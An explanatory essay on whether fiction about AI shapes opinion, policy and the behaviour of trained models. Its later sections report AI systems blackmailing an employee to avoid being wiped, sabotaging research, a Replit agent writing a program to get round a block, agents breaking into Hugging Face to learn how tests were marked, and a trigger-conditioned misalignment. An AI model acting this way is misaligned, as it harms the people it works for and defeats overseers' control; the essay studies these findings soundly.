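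The best evidence that a dark story can change a moral judgement comes from fiction about unjust governments. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, ran three experiments with 272 adults, recruited online, and about 700 students. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel elite forces children to fight to the death, and watched scenes from the film. Others saw nothing. In the first experiment, a further group read and watched parts of *Divergent*, a similar story. Everyone then used a slider, from 0 for never to 100 for always, to rate whether various actions are justifiable against a government that people think is unjust. The averages from the three experiments combined were:

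| Action | No story | *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Damaging property | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The story made people more tolerant of violence but no more tolerant of peaceful disobedience, which most of them already accepted. In their article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe rises of about seven or eight percentage points, but these are points on the slider, not the share of people who changed their minds. Even after reading the story, the average answer on armed rebellion was much closer to "never" than to "always".

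Jones and Paris also tested which part of the story mattered. In the second experiment, some people watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have nothing to do with tyranny, and became no more willing to justify violence. In the third, some read and watched real news about Thai police using tear gas and water cannons against protesters. This also had little effect. An invented injustice may therefore have moved people more than a real one, although American students probably already knew *The Hunger Games* and may have known nothing about Thai politics.

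The third experiment is the weakest. People who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion about five points higher than people who had seen nothing, but the comparison included only about 155 people, so those differences could be due to chance. The *Hunger Games* viewers did rate violent protest significantly higher than people who saw the Thai news. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which check for a change only in the expected direction, so a result can pass with weaker evidence. But they found rises in all three experiments, which is more reassuring than a rise in only one.

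These experiments are relevant to Suzy Shepherd's worry that gloomy films about AI discourage people from acting. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports no evidence that dystopian fiction reduced political trust or people's sense that they could influence politics. Participants were also just as likely to say they intended to sign petitions or volunteer. But *The Hunger Games* has a heroine who fights back, while the writers in *Writing Doom* reject one way of winning after another. A story about rebellion is therefore a poor test of how audiences respond to a film that leaves them with nothing to try.

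### The imagination gap

Interviews can show how people use a film when they think about the future for themselves, which sliders can't. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 30 students in Budapest between October 2021 and April 2022 and another 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. All were aged between 19 and 23, and none was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The interviewers asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, however unlikely. Separately, they asked what the students thought would really happen.

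Students easily imagined bad futures, describing uprisings, dictatorships run by machines and people who no longer had anything useful to do. About a third sometimes just named a film and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One student answered the question about a distant, negative future with "Like the Matrix!"

The descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student said that health care and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Others imagined machines doing the dishes, or a house that obeyed spoken commands. Many of these futures were mainly more convenient versions of the present, while the bad ones often changed the whole of society. Vicsek and Pinter use the term "imagination gap" to describe how people can imagine bad AI futures more easily and in more detail than good ones. They attribute the gap to films, which have given people many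 ready-made plots for disaster but very few for a good life with AI.

Only 15 of the 60 people said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. A film's plot can spread through jokes and conversation to people who have never watched it, which makes it even harder to find an unaffected group for comparison.

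Students who used films to describe the future didn't necessarily believe them. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most said that it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. They often placed the truthful part in the distant future, typically 100 to 200 years away. This lets a person take a danger seriously without having to do anything about it, which doesn't help a film-maker who wants viewers to support a law this year.

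A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they reacted against them and became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. They also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. The Pentagon official who reassured Stuart Russell about Skynet is an example. Warnings that borrow a famous plot to get attention risk being dismissed in the same way.

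The two rounds of interviews happened to fall before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the first round, many students had no experience of advanced AI, so films were often their main source of ideas about it. Several mentioned Siri but didn't consider it real AI. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions, and relied less on films. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that machines wouldn't produce real art for the foreseeable future, but by the second round some worried that machines were already doing so.

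After using a chatbot, some students thought the films' warnings might be justified because it could already talk so well, while others thought it showed how exaggerated the films were. The second round involved different people from the first, so the researchers couldn't tell how any one person's views had changed. But the general shift is what one would expect, because people with no experience of AI have to rely on what they have seen on screen.

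The study's main weakness is that it can't show that films cause the imagination gap. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment, whatever the subject. A car accident, for example, gives people more to describe than a safe drive home. To test this, researchers could ask people to imagine good and bad futures for a technology that has inspired few films, such as a new kind of battery. If the gap were just as wide, films about AI would probably not be the cause. The interviewers also asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged people to think of science fiction. Interviews with 60 students in one city can show how people reason, but they can't establish how common that reasoning is.

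### Warnings without a plot

Warning stories should be compared with simply telling people about the danger. Suppose a campaign group asks 500 people to estimate the chance of human extinction, shows them non-fiction material about AI and asks them again. The average estimate rises from 13% to 20%.

The group can't conclude that its material works, because it had no control group to show how the estimates would have changed without it. People who answer the same question twice within a short time can usually guess that the researchers hope for a different answer. Thinking about extinction for a while might also raise the estimate, whatever people were reading. If a control group had read about gardening between the two questions, its average might have risen from 13% to 17%. The material about AI could then account for only three points of the seven-point rise.

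An average also doesn't show how many people changed their estimates. An average rise of seven points could mean that all 500 people raised their estimates by seven points, or that 35 of them went from 0% to 100% while the others stayed where they were. A campaigner would want to know which had happened, because the first would be a mild shift in public opinion and the second a small number of converts.

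People can also believe in a danger without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. It suggests this is partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of humanity with their own lives. In a test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

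This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi's finding that catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, because people can become more worried without acting. A message can also do well in a test without getting anyone to attend a meeting. But if the ranking also holds for fiction, *M3GAN*, in which a machine comes between a grieving child and her aunt, has a more promising subject than *Writing Doom*. A film-maker would then have to choose between warning about the danger she thinks is worst and the one her audience will act on.

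### How to test a takeover film

None of the experiments described above showed people a film in which an AI takes over. A short film would suit an experiment, since participants could watch all of it online. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch the film, watch an equally good film about something else, or read the takeover film's argument in plain prose. If the readers changed their minds as much as the takeover film's viewers did, the acting and plot would have added little to the argument's effect.

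The groups would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each is

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. With that many people, researchers have about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$. The gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment was 0.17, so finding an effect that small would take about 550 people per group. Appel and colleagues had about 28 per group, enough to find only effects larger than about 0.75. An experiment with three groups of 550 would be expensive, but probably cheaper than making many films that don't work.

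Researchers would also need to ask more than whether people were worried. They could ask how likely people think loss of control is, and by when, since a film might only make them imagine a disaster 200 years away. They could give participants a few pounds and let them donate some of it to a campaign, because donating is better evidence of concern than rating their worry on a slider. They should ask again some weeks later, as Appel and colleagues did.

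The most useful question might be about a case that doesn't look like the film. The researchers could describe the town that lets a program run its dam without an engineer's signature, and ask whether anything needs to change. A viewer who leaves the film afraid of robots but sees nothing wrong at the dam has missed the point of the warning. People who already knew about HAL and Skynet might do worse on this question than others, so the researchers should record which films each person had already seen.

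Researchers would need to test several takeover films, because the effect of a single film might come from a particular actor or a good joke. Ideally, they would include one film in which somebody finds a way to prevent the disaster and one in which nobody does. Comparing those two would test Shepherd's worry directly. Even then, the results would come from people whom researchers had paid to watch, and might not apply to YouTube viewers, who choose the film for themselves.

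## Have warning stories changed policy?

A film-maker who wants a new law may need to persuade only one viewer with the authority to order the change, rather than the wider public. People who believe in the power of warning stories therefore like to tell of a president who watched a film and then changed a policy.

The trouble is that presidents watch a lot of films and sign a lot of documents. Ronald Reagan's former assistant press secretary, Mark Weinberg, remembers film nights on Fridays and Saturdays at Camp David, the president's country retreat. With so many films, a few would have come shortly before a related decision by luck alone. A claim that a story changed policy should therefore pass three tests:

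- The story came out before officials made the decision.
- A documented path leads from the story to the decision, through people who said or wrote down what they did because of it.
- The decision wasn't already on its way.

Whether officials would have made the same decision without the film is the hardest thing to check, because nobody can rerun history without it. Suppose officials had an 80% chance of issuing an order without a film and a 90% chance with it, and that the film never dissuaded them from issuing it. In 100 histories with the film, they would issue the order in 90, but in 80 of those they would have done so anyway. The film made the order more likely, but if we see both the film and the order, there is only about a one in nine chance that the film made the difference.

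### *WarGames*

In John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), the US Air Force discovers in a drill that many of its officers won't launch their missiles, so it gives the job to a computer. David Lightman, a teenager, has his home computer dial one phone number after another in search of a games company. He reaches the military's computer instead and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer doesn't distinguish the game from a real war, and it keeps trying to win after David hangs up. It is close to launching the missiles when he gets it to play noughts and crosses against itself. It learns that some games have no winner, simulates every possible nuclear war and concludes, "The only winning move is not to play." The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* calls this the film's most memorable line.

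The film therefore warns that an outsider can break into an important computer, and that people who hand a decision to a machine may be unable to take it back. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the script with Walter Parkes, says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that the second warning delighted General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. Hartinger complained that the Defense Department was always trying to get humans out of the loop so that he could move faster.

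The break-in was more realistic than most viewers could have known. According to *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war by the journalist Fred Kaplan, the writers doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by phone, so they asked Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software, told them that the computer was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but that officers who wanted to work from home at the weekend left a way in. In 1967 he had written a paper warning that anyone who got into one part of a computer network could get into the rest.

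President Reagan saw *WarGames* on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lasker, whose parents were friends of the Reagans and had often hosted them for dinner, arranged the screening with Nancy Reagan's office. According to Weinberg, who was there, Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen. The president's doctor said that it could and that he had done it himself, but he meant David's trick of making a free phone call with the ring from a drinks can.

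Four days later, Reagan was discussing missiles and arms talks with cabinet members, military advisers and sixteen members of Congress when he put down his notes and described the plot at length. Some of the legislators tried not to smile. Then he asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was much worse than he thought.

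Vessey's staff had got this answer from Donald Latham, a senior Pentagon official who had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question led to memos, studies and working groups that ended in a directive called NSDD-145. Reagan signed it on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after he saw the film. Kaplan drew on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library, according to The Loop's *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack* (2016), which reprints the opening of his *New York Times* article.

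### How much credit does *WarGames* deserve?

*WarGames* clearly came before the directive, and several witnesses can describe how the Camp David screening led to Vessey's answer. The connection between his answer and the directive is harder to trace.

The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft of the directive and a cover note from that September. According to the note, Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, nearly twelve weeks after Reagan's question. The official who wrote the note warned that the NSA's draft significantly changed the scope of Carter's policy by including computers, but didn't mention the film.

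The timing fits Kaplan's account, because officials added computers to the draft within three months of Reagan learning how vulnerable the machines were. But they had another reason to include them. The final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), states that the old distinction between telecommunications and computing was disappearing. Officials rewriting a telecommunications policy in 1983 could have noticed that without seeing a film. The directive is also mainly about foreign spies, with a brief mention of terrorists and criminals, and does not mention teenagers who break into computers out of curiosity.

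Much of the work had begun before the film. The NSA's official history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), describes a 1972 test in which people at a distant terminal took control of a Defense Intelligence Agency computer system. The Pentagon opened a computer security centre at the NSA in January 1981. Carter's officials had already been fighting over which agency should control policy on secure communications, and the NSA's director had stalled them in the hope of a better deal from Reagan.

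Johnson, an official historian, attributes the directive to Soviet eavesdropping, poor security at the Moscow embassy, concern about computer break-ins and pressure from deGraffenreid and his colleagues. He also lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring as a cause, but John Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. Johnson's explanation doesn't mention *WarGames*, but given this error, the omission is weak evidence that the film had no effect.

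A new policy on secure communications was probably coming anyway. The film led a president to ask about computers, and he had an answer within a week. It may also have helped to widen the policy to include computers, or brought it forward. That is more influence than most films have, but it does not support the claim that a Hollywood film created American cybersecurity policy.

Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer who spoke to MEL Magazine, thinks the film worked because it bypassed the officials who had ignored Ware's warning for years. Bankston overstates the neglect, since Ware sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and the new centre did the kind of work he had recommended. But Ware had been making his case since the 1960s, and the screenwriters got a version of it to the president in one evening. Reagan also used the film sensibly, by asking somebody who could check whether its scenario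 was realistic.

The president's directive did not settle the policy for long. It put the NSA in charge of standards for government computer security and gave it a role in advising private companies. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, thought an agency that spied on foreigners should have no such power over Americans. In 1987, Congress passed a law that gave most of the civilian work to the National Bureau of Standards. Kaplan says the issue then faded from high-level politics. When real break-ins revived it under President Clinton, he says, senior officials were shocked by what seemed to them a new threat.

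There is less evidence that the other warning in *WarGames*, about taking people out of the loop, changed policy. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was the main model for David Lightman, says that both superpowers took weapons systems offline after the film and put more humans in charge. He offers no documents, and NSDD-145 is about keeping intruders out, with no rule about who decides to launch a missile. The warning about hackers may have had more effect because a powerful agency, the NSA, already wanted the job of securing computers, while the general who wanted to keep humans in the loop was arguing with his own department.

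According to Bankston, *WarGames* also reached Congress, where committees watched clips from it while they worked on the first federal laws against hacking, which passed in 1984 and led to the broader Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. A clip shown at a hearing is good evidence that a film was part of the argument. But Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a computer-crime bill in 1977, and in the summer of 1983 the news widely covered young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into a computer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Legislators who had heard about Milwaukee already knew that teenagers could do this, so the clips may mainly have helped them explain the problem.

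David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this sort of thing "the WarGames effect". He found that scientists often advise film-makers in the hope of frightening the public into supporting their cause. The advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course to hit Earth, wanted people to stop laughing at the idea. Kirby says public hearings followed, but Congress had asked NASA to look into the danger several years earlier, and in 1994 astronomers had watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter.

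### *The Day After*

Five months after *WarGames* opened, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys much of Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million Americans watched it, and researchers surveyed some of them about their attitudes to nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the study that compared different messages about AI, says the film succeeded in changing public opinion and policy, based on a 1989 paper from this research by Schofield and Pavelchak.

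A survey of viewers can show that a film changed opinions, but showing that it changed policy requires separate evidence. Ronald Reagan saw the nuclear war film *The Day After* in October 1983, before its broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. The diary entry documents the film's effect on his mood, but it doesn't show that the film led to the treaty.

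The film's effect on what Reagan did is much less clear. In the same diary entry, he concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Weinberg flatly denies that films changed Reagan's views on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, which he says Reagan had formed long before. As a loyal aide, Weinberg has some reason to reject the idea that television shaped the president's policy. But Kaplan also gives a different reason for the change in Reagan's approach. Reagan came to see that American military tactics and his own rhetoric were making the Soviets nervous, and after 1985 he had Gorbachev to negotiate with.

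*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also explains why a warning about nuclear war might work when a warning about AI doesn't. Viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many older people around the world had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so the film reminded them of something that had happened. Nobody remembers an AI takeover, so a film about one has to persuade viewers without the help of memory. This explanation is plausible, but *WarGames* doesn't fit it very well, because it frightened a president with something few people had experienced.

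### Killer robots in Geneva

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often hear that they have watched too many films. Charli Carpenter, who also tested the effect of the phrase "killer robots", interviewed leading activists and attended important campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She found that science fiction had not driven the activists to act, although commentators tend to assume it had. It was more useful in helping rival policy communities talk to each other. For example, an arms-control lawyer and a roboticist may disagree about what "autonomous" means but can both refer to the Terminator.

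Activists have a reason to play down the influence of films, because opponents accuse them of exaggeration. Carpenter observed the campaign, so she didn't have to rely only on what people told her about their motives. Duck of Minerva quotes a veteran campaigner, Marc Garlasco, who thinks science fiction is "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentions it. He recommends bringing it up first, then dropping it and talking about the real world.

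*Slaughterbots* came too late to get autonomous weapons onto the United Nations' agenda. Delegates from 87 countries had already discussed them in Geneva in May 2014, according to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), more than three years before the film came out. *The Terminator* came out thirty years before that meeting, but a film that old predates almost any recent policy discussion, so we can't judge its influence from the order of events.

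It is also unclear what decision anyone could credit to these stories. The film *Slaughterbots* may have kept some delegates interested during the years of talks on autonomous weapons, but governments had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked them to conclude one by 2026, and the group of government experts in Geneva was due to report to a review conference in November of that year.

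### *Mission: Impossible* and *AI 2027*

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), an AI called the Entity tricks a Russian submarine into destroying itself. President Biden watched the film at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

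Reed is a better witness than most because he was in the room and worked on the policy, but he said only that the film added to Biden's concern. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in 2022. On 21 July 2023, nine days after the film opened in American cinemas, it announced that it was already developing an executive order. The film may have made the president more eager to sign the order, but it can hardly have been the reason his staff started writing it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

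Vice-President Vance read *AI 2027* in the spring of 2025 and mentioned it that May in an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. This was a reasonable thing to take from *AI 2027*, which describes a race between an American company and a Chinese rival, but it wasn't written to encourage one.

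Two months later, the administration published America's AI Action Plan, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites as an example of policy that favours technology companies and faster development over reducing risks. Vance read the scenario, but no public record connects his reading with anything in the plan. If the plan had called for a slowdown, people would probably now say that *AI 2027* changed his mind, though the evidence for that would be no better.

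## Do stories about dangerous AI make AI systems behave worse?

People who write warnings about AI usually hope to reach voters or presidents, but their work also ends up in the text that companies use to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some researchers worry that a model trained on enough stories about treacherous machines will start to act like them.

A company builds a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and to do this well it has to learn how different characters tend to behave. In the best-known stories, for example, the AI resists being shut down, so a model trained on them will predict resistance after the words "The engineer reached for the off switch, and the AI". In post-training, the company trains the model to answer people as a helpful AI assistant. The model usually plays this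 character as it was trained to, but in a situation that post-training didn't cover, it may fall back on what AIs usually do in the pretraining text.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in a March 2025 essay and called it self-fulfilling misalignment. It applies to any text that describes misaligned AI, so research papers and news reports could do the same harm as novels. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He began to suspect this because several kinds of misbehaviour in real models closely match what people had predicted online. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may find only what they already expect, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

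Models can pick up a habit from a description of it. In an experiment that Transformer describes, researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. During training, Claude 4 sometimes behaved like a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research, probably because published transcripts of that research had got into its training text. Those transcripts recorded an experiment, so the incident supports Turner's hypothesis but not the part about science fiction.

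### Four models, four mixes of text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared models whose training differed only in the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which makes it far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There were four mixes of text:

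- ordinary text, mostly from the web, as a baseline;
- the same text with most of the material about AI filtered out;
- ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behave badly;
- ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs that behave well.

The invented documents made up about 1% of the text in the last two mixes. They included mock research papers, news articles, science-fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

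The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Another AI wrote the questions from material on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. Each of the 2,671 main questions had thousands of invented documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they test whether a lesson carries over to situations the documents didn't cover.

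The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the models had also been through identical post-training, and the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Main questions | Second set | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
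| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Filtering out the text about AI helped, and adding good examples helped much more. Adding bad examples raised the rate by six points on the main questions but made no difference on the second set. After post-training, though, the model trained on the bad examples did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen a lot of it early.

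However, when the researchers saved the bad examples for the last 1% of training, the model chose the misaligned action 74% of the time on the main questions and 68% on the second set. After post-training, it still did so 43% of the time on the main questions, compared with 34% for the baseline. Bad examples can therefore do lasting harm if they are concentrated near the end of training. Novels and film reviews are presumably scattered throughout a company's training text, which is more like the earlier, less concentrated exposure.

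The late additions are also the best evidence of harm because a habit of choosing answers by their position can't explain the 74% rate of misaligned choices that followed them. Tice and colleagues found that the baseline was the model most inclined to choose this way. They asked every question in both orders, so the habit pushes a score towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing. If a model like the filtered one picked the first answer 60% of the time out of habit, its rate would rise from 31% to about 35% without the model becoming any less aligned. Position could therefore explain part of the gap between the filtered model and the baseline, which scored 45%, though probably not most of it. Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance, since the researchers trained each model only once.

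We can't tell from the study how much of the harm comes from fiction. The filter targeted text about AI in general as well as sinister non-human characters such as HAL. It removed more than 9% of the pretraining text, including research, news and ordinary discussion of AI as well as novels. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to train one model with only the stories about dangerous AI removed, and another with an equal amount of other fiction removed.

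Tice and colleagues tested two sets of fiction about good AIs. One contained 5,219 rewritten classics, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented label. Both sets worked much less well than the documents written to match the questions, though the second helped somewhat when the researchers told the model that it was the virtuous being. They point out that most of a story is scenery, plot and other characters, while their documents were entirely about what an AI did and why. If that explains the weaker results, a small model may also learn less from a novel about a murderous computer than the plot would suggest.

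### Claude and the blackmail test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain what had gone wrong in models that people actually use. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, a model handled email for an invented organisation. In one version, the model had the goal of serving American interests and learned from the emails that an employee called Kyle was about to wipe it and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose such an affair unless the employee backed down. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account for the public, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

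Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations. The company might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour in the part of post-training that teaches good conduct, or in the part that teaches skills. Or post-training might have left a gap, which the model filled with habits from pretraining. The researchers now think the gap was largely responsible. At the time, nearly all of Claude's training in good conduct consisted of conversations, while the test required it to act on its own using email.

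Several results support them. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If post-training had been teaching the model to blackmail, misbehaviour should have risen. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, and it behaved much worse when the researchers gave it a random name instead of Claude. Post-training had apparently tied the model's good behaviour partly to the name. The researchers also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. That model misbehaved significantly less in the tests, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

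All this is reasonable evidence that the problem began in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues go further and write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science-fiction stories, many of which show badly behaved ones. But they didn't trace the behaviour to particular texts or train a version of Claude without science fiction to see whether it still blackmailed people. The success of the good stories doesn't settle the question either, because they could have improved the model's behaviour whatever had caused the problem.

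Training an experimental model on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on positive stories, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In other comparisons, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories are about ordinary difficult conversations, and they describe the AI's thoughts as well as its actions. The benefit of the constitutional documents persisted through further training.

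Reasons seem to matter in other kinds of training too. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, it fell to about 3%. This may be why Anthropic's stories succeeded and the rewritten *Huckleberry Finn* didn't, although Claude is also a much more capable model. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which ingredient is necessary, and that any set of stories about kind AIs might have worked.

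### From "most likely" to a headline

Anthropic publicly attributed the blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include research papers and blog posts about the dangers of AI as well as fiction. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) mentioned only science fiction. It also left out the researchers' qualifier "most likely", which the article quoted, so someone who saw only the headline would think Anthropic had established the cause.

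The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had fixed the problem with a dataset in which fictional AIs make better choices in "the same kinds of cornering scenarios". This seems to confuse two methods. The positive stories weren't about such scenarios. The examples that closely resembled the test came from a different experiment. Kutasov and colleagues say only two released models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on such examples.

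Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is less impressive because the model had trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had the same sort of training, and it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Claude Opus 4.5 scored perfectly without that training, so its result is better evidence that the broader methods work. The Jerusalem Post gave a fairer summary, reporting that principles and examples together had proved more effective than examples alone.

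Even a perfect test score covers only the failures that the test checks for. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for other failures and found some, including secret sabotage and help with fraud, in newer models from several developers.

### Other explanations

The blackmail test reads like a thriller, with an affair, a deadline and one person who can stop the AI from being wiped. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated it as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it as such stories usually go. If so, the model might have learned what to do from stories about human blackmailers, and removing every film about AI from its training text might have changed little. The Next Web rejects the defence that the model was only playing a role, because the harm is the same either way. That is true, but the explanation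 still matters for predicting how often blackmail will happen, since most offices give an AI fewer cues that it is in a thriller.

Fiction is hardly needed to explain other misbehaviour. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's conduct more than pretraining does, and that its influence will grow. Companies increasingly train models by rewarding them for solving hard problems, which may teach them to treat everything except success as an obstacle. The article cites an AI agent at Replit, a software company, that edited a file after people had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get round the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "fitness-seeking" for motives centred on doing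 well in training and tests. That description fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test was marked, better than any film does.

One result from Tice and colleagues also suggests that ordinary training matters a great deal. They tested OLMo 2, an open model about the same size as their own, without adding any documents about AI. After its usual post-training, and with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 8% of the time. Their own model reached 9% only after training on millions of invented documents. OLMo 2's pretraining was also different, so we can't tell which part of its training explains the result.

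AI Futures Project's article cited Claude 4, then current, as proof that post-training outweighs pretraining, since the model mostly behaved like the assistant it was supposed to be. A reader replied that the article was too dismissive of the possibility that a model falls back on characters from pretraining when a situation is unlike anything in post-training. Kutasov and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about the blackmail. The two views are compatible if post-training governs how a model usually behaves and pretraining matters most in situations that post-training didn't cover.

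A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article thinks the hypothesis is mistaken. The writer argues that machines misbehave in both fiction and reality because staying on and gaining power help with almost any goal. Some of the blackmailing models did reason this way. One wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability" to serve American interests. But a model could also have learned this argument from text, since people have been publishing it for years. And if the model was only working out what its goal required, it is hard to see why stories about kindly AIs would reduce the blackmail so much, unless they changed how much weight it gave to anything besides the goal.

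### How long do the lessons last?

What a model learns from documents may fade with further training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used about 3,000 invented documents to make a small model more compassionate towards animals. The model then scored 77% on the paper's test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The effect of Tice and colleagues' aligned examples lasted through more than two million training conversations, but they had used millions of documents. A bad lesson from a few novels can presumably fade too.

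More worryingly, good examples may hide a bad lesson without removing it. Qureshi summarises an interview with the researcher Owain Evans about his experiments mixing harmful and harmless training material. In one, a model trained on both dangerous seafood recipes and normal recipes behaved well in general, but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea. Similarly, a model trained on stories of good AIs might pass every test set in an office but still go wrong in a situation resembling *2001*, and testers would miss the problem unless they thought to test that situation.

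### Should writers keep quiet?

A single story is a tiny part of what a model learns from. A 5,000-word story is about 6,700 tokens, or one part in 75 million of the text that Tice and colleagues used for pretraining. Their misaligned examples at that stage were as long as about 750,000 such stories combined, and raised the rate on the main questions by only six points. A famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because reviews, jokes and essays repeat its plot. But HAL is already in the training text, and would still be there if a novelist abandoned a new book about a dangerous computer.

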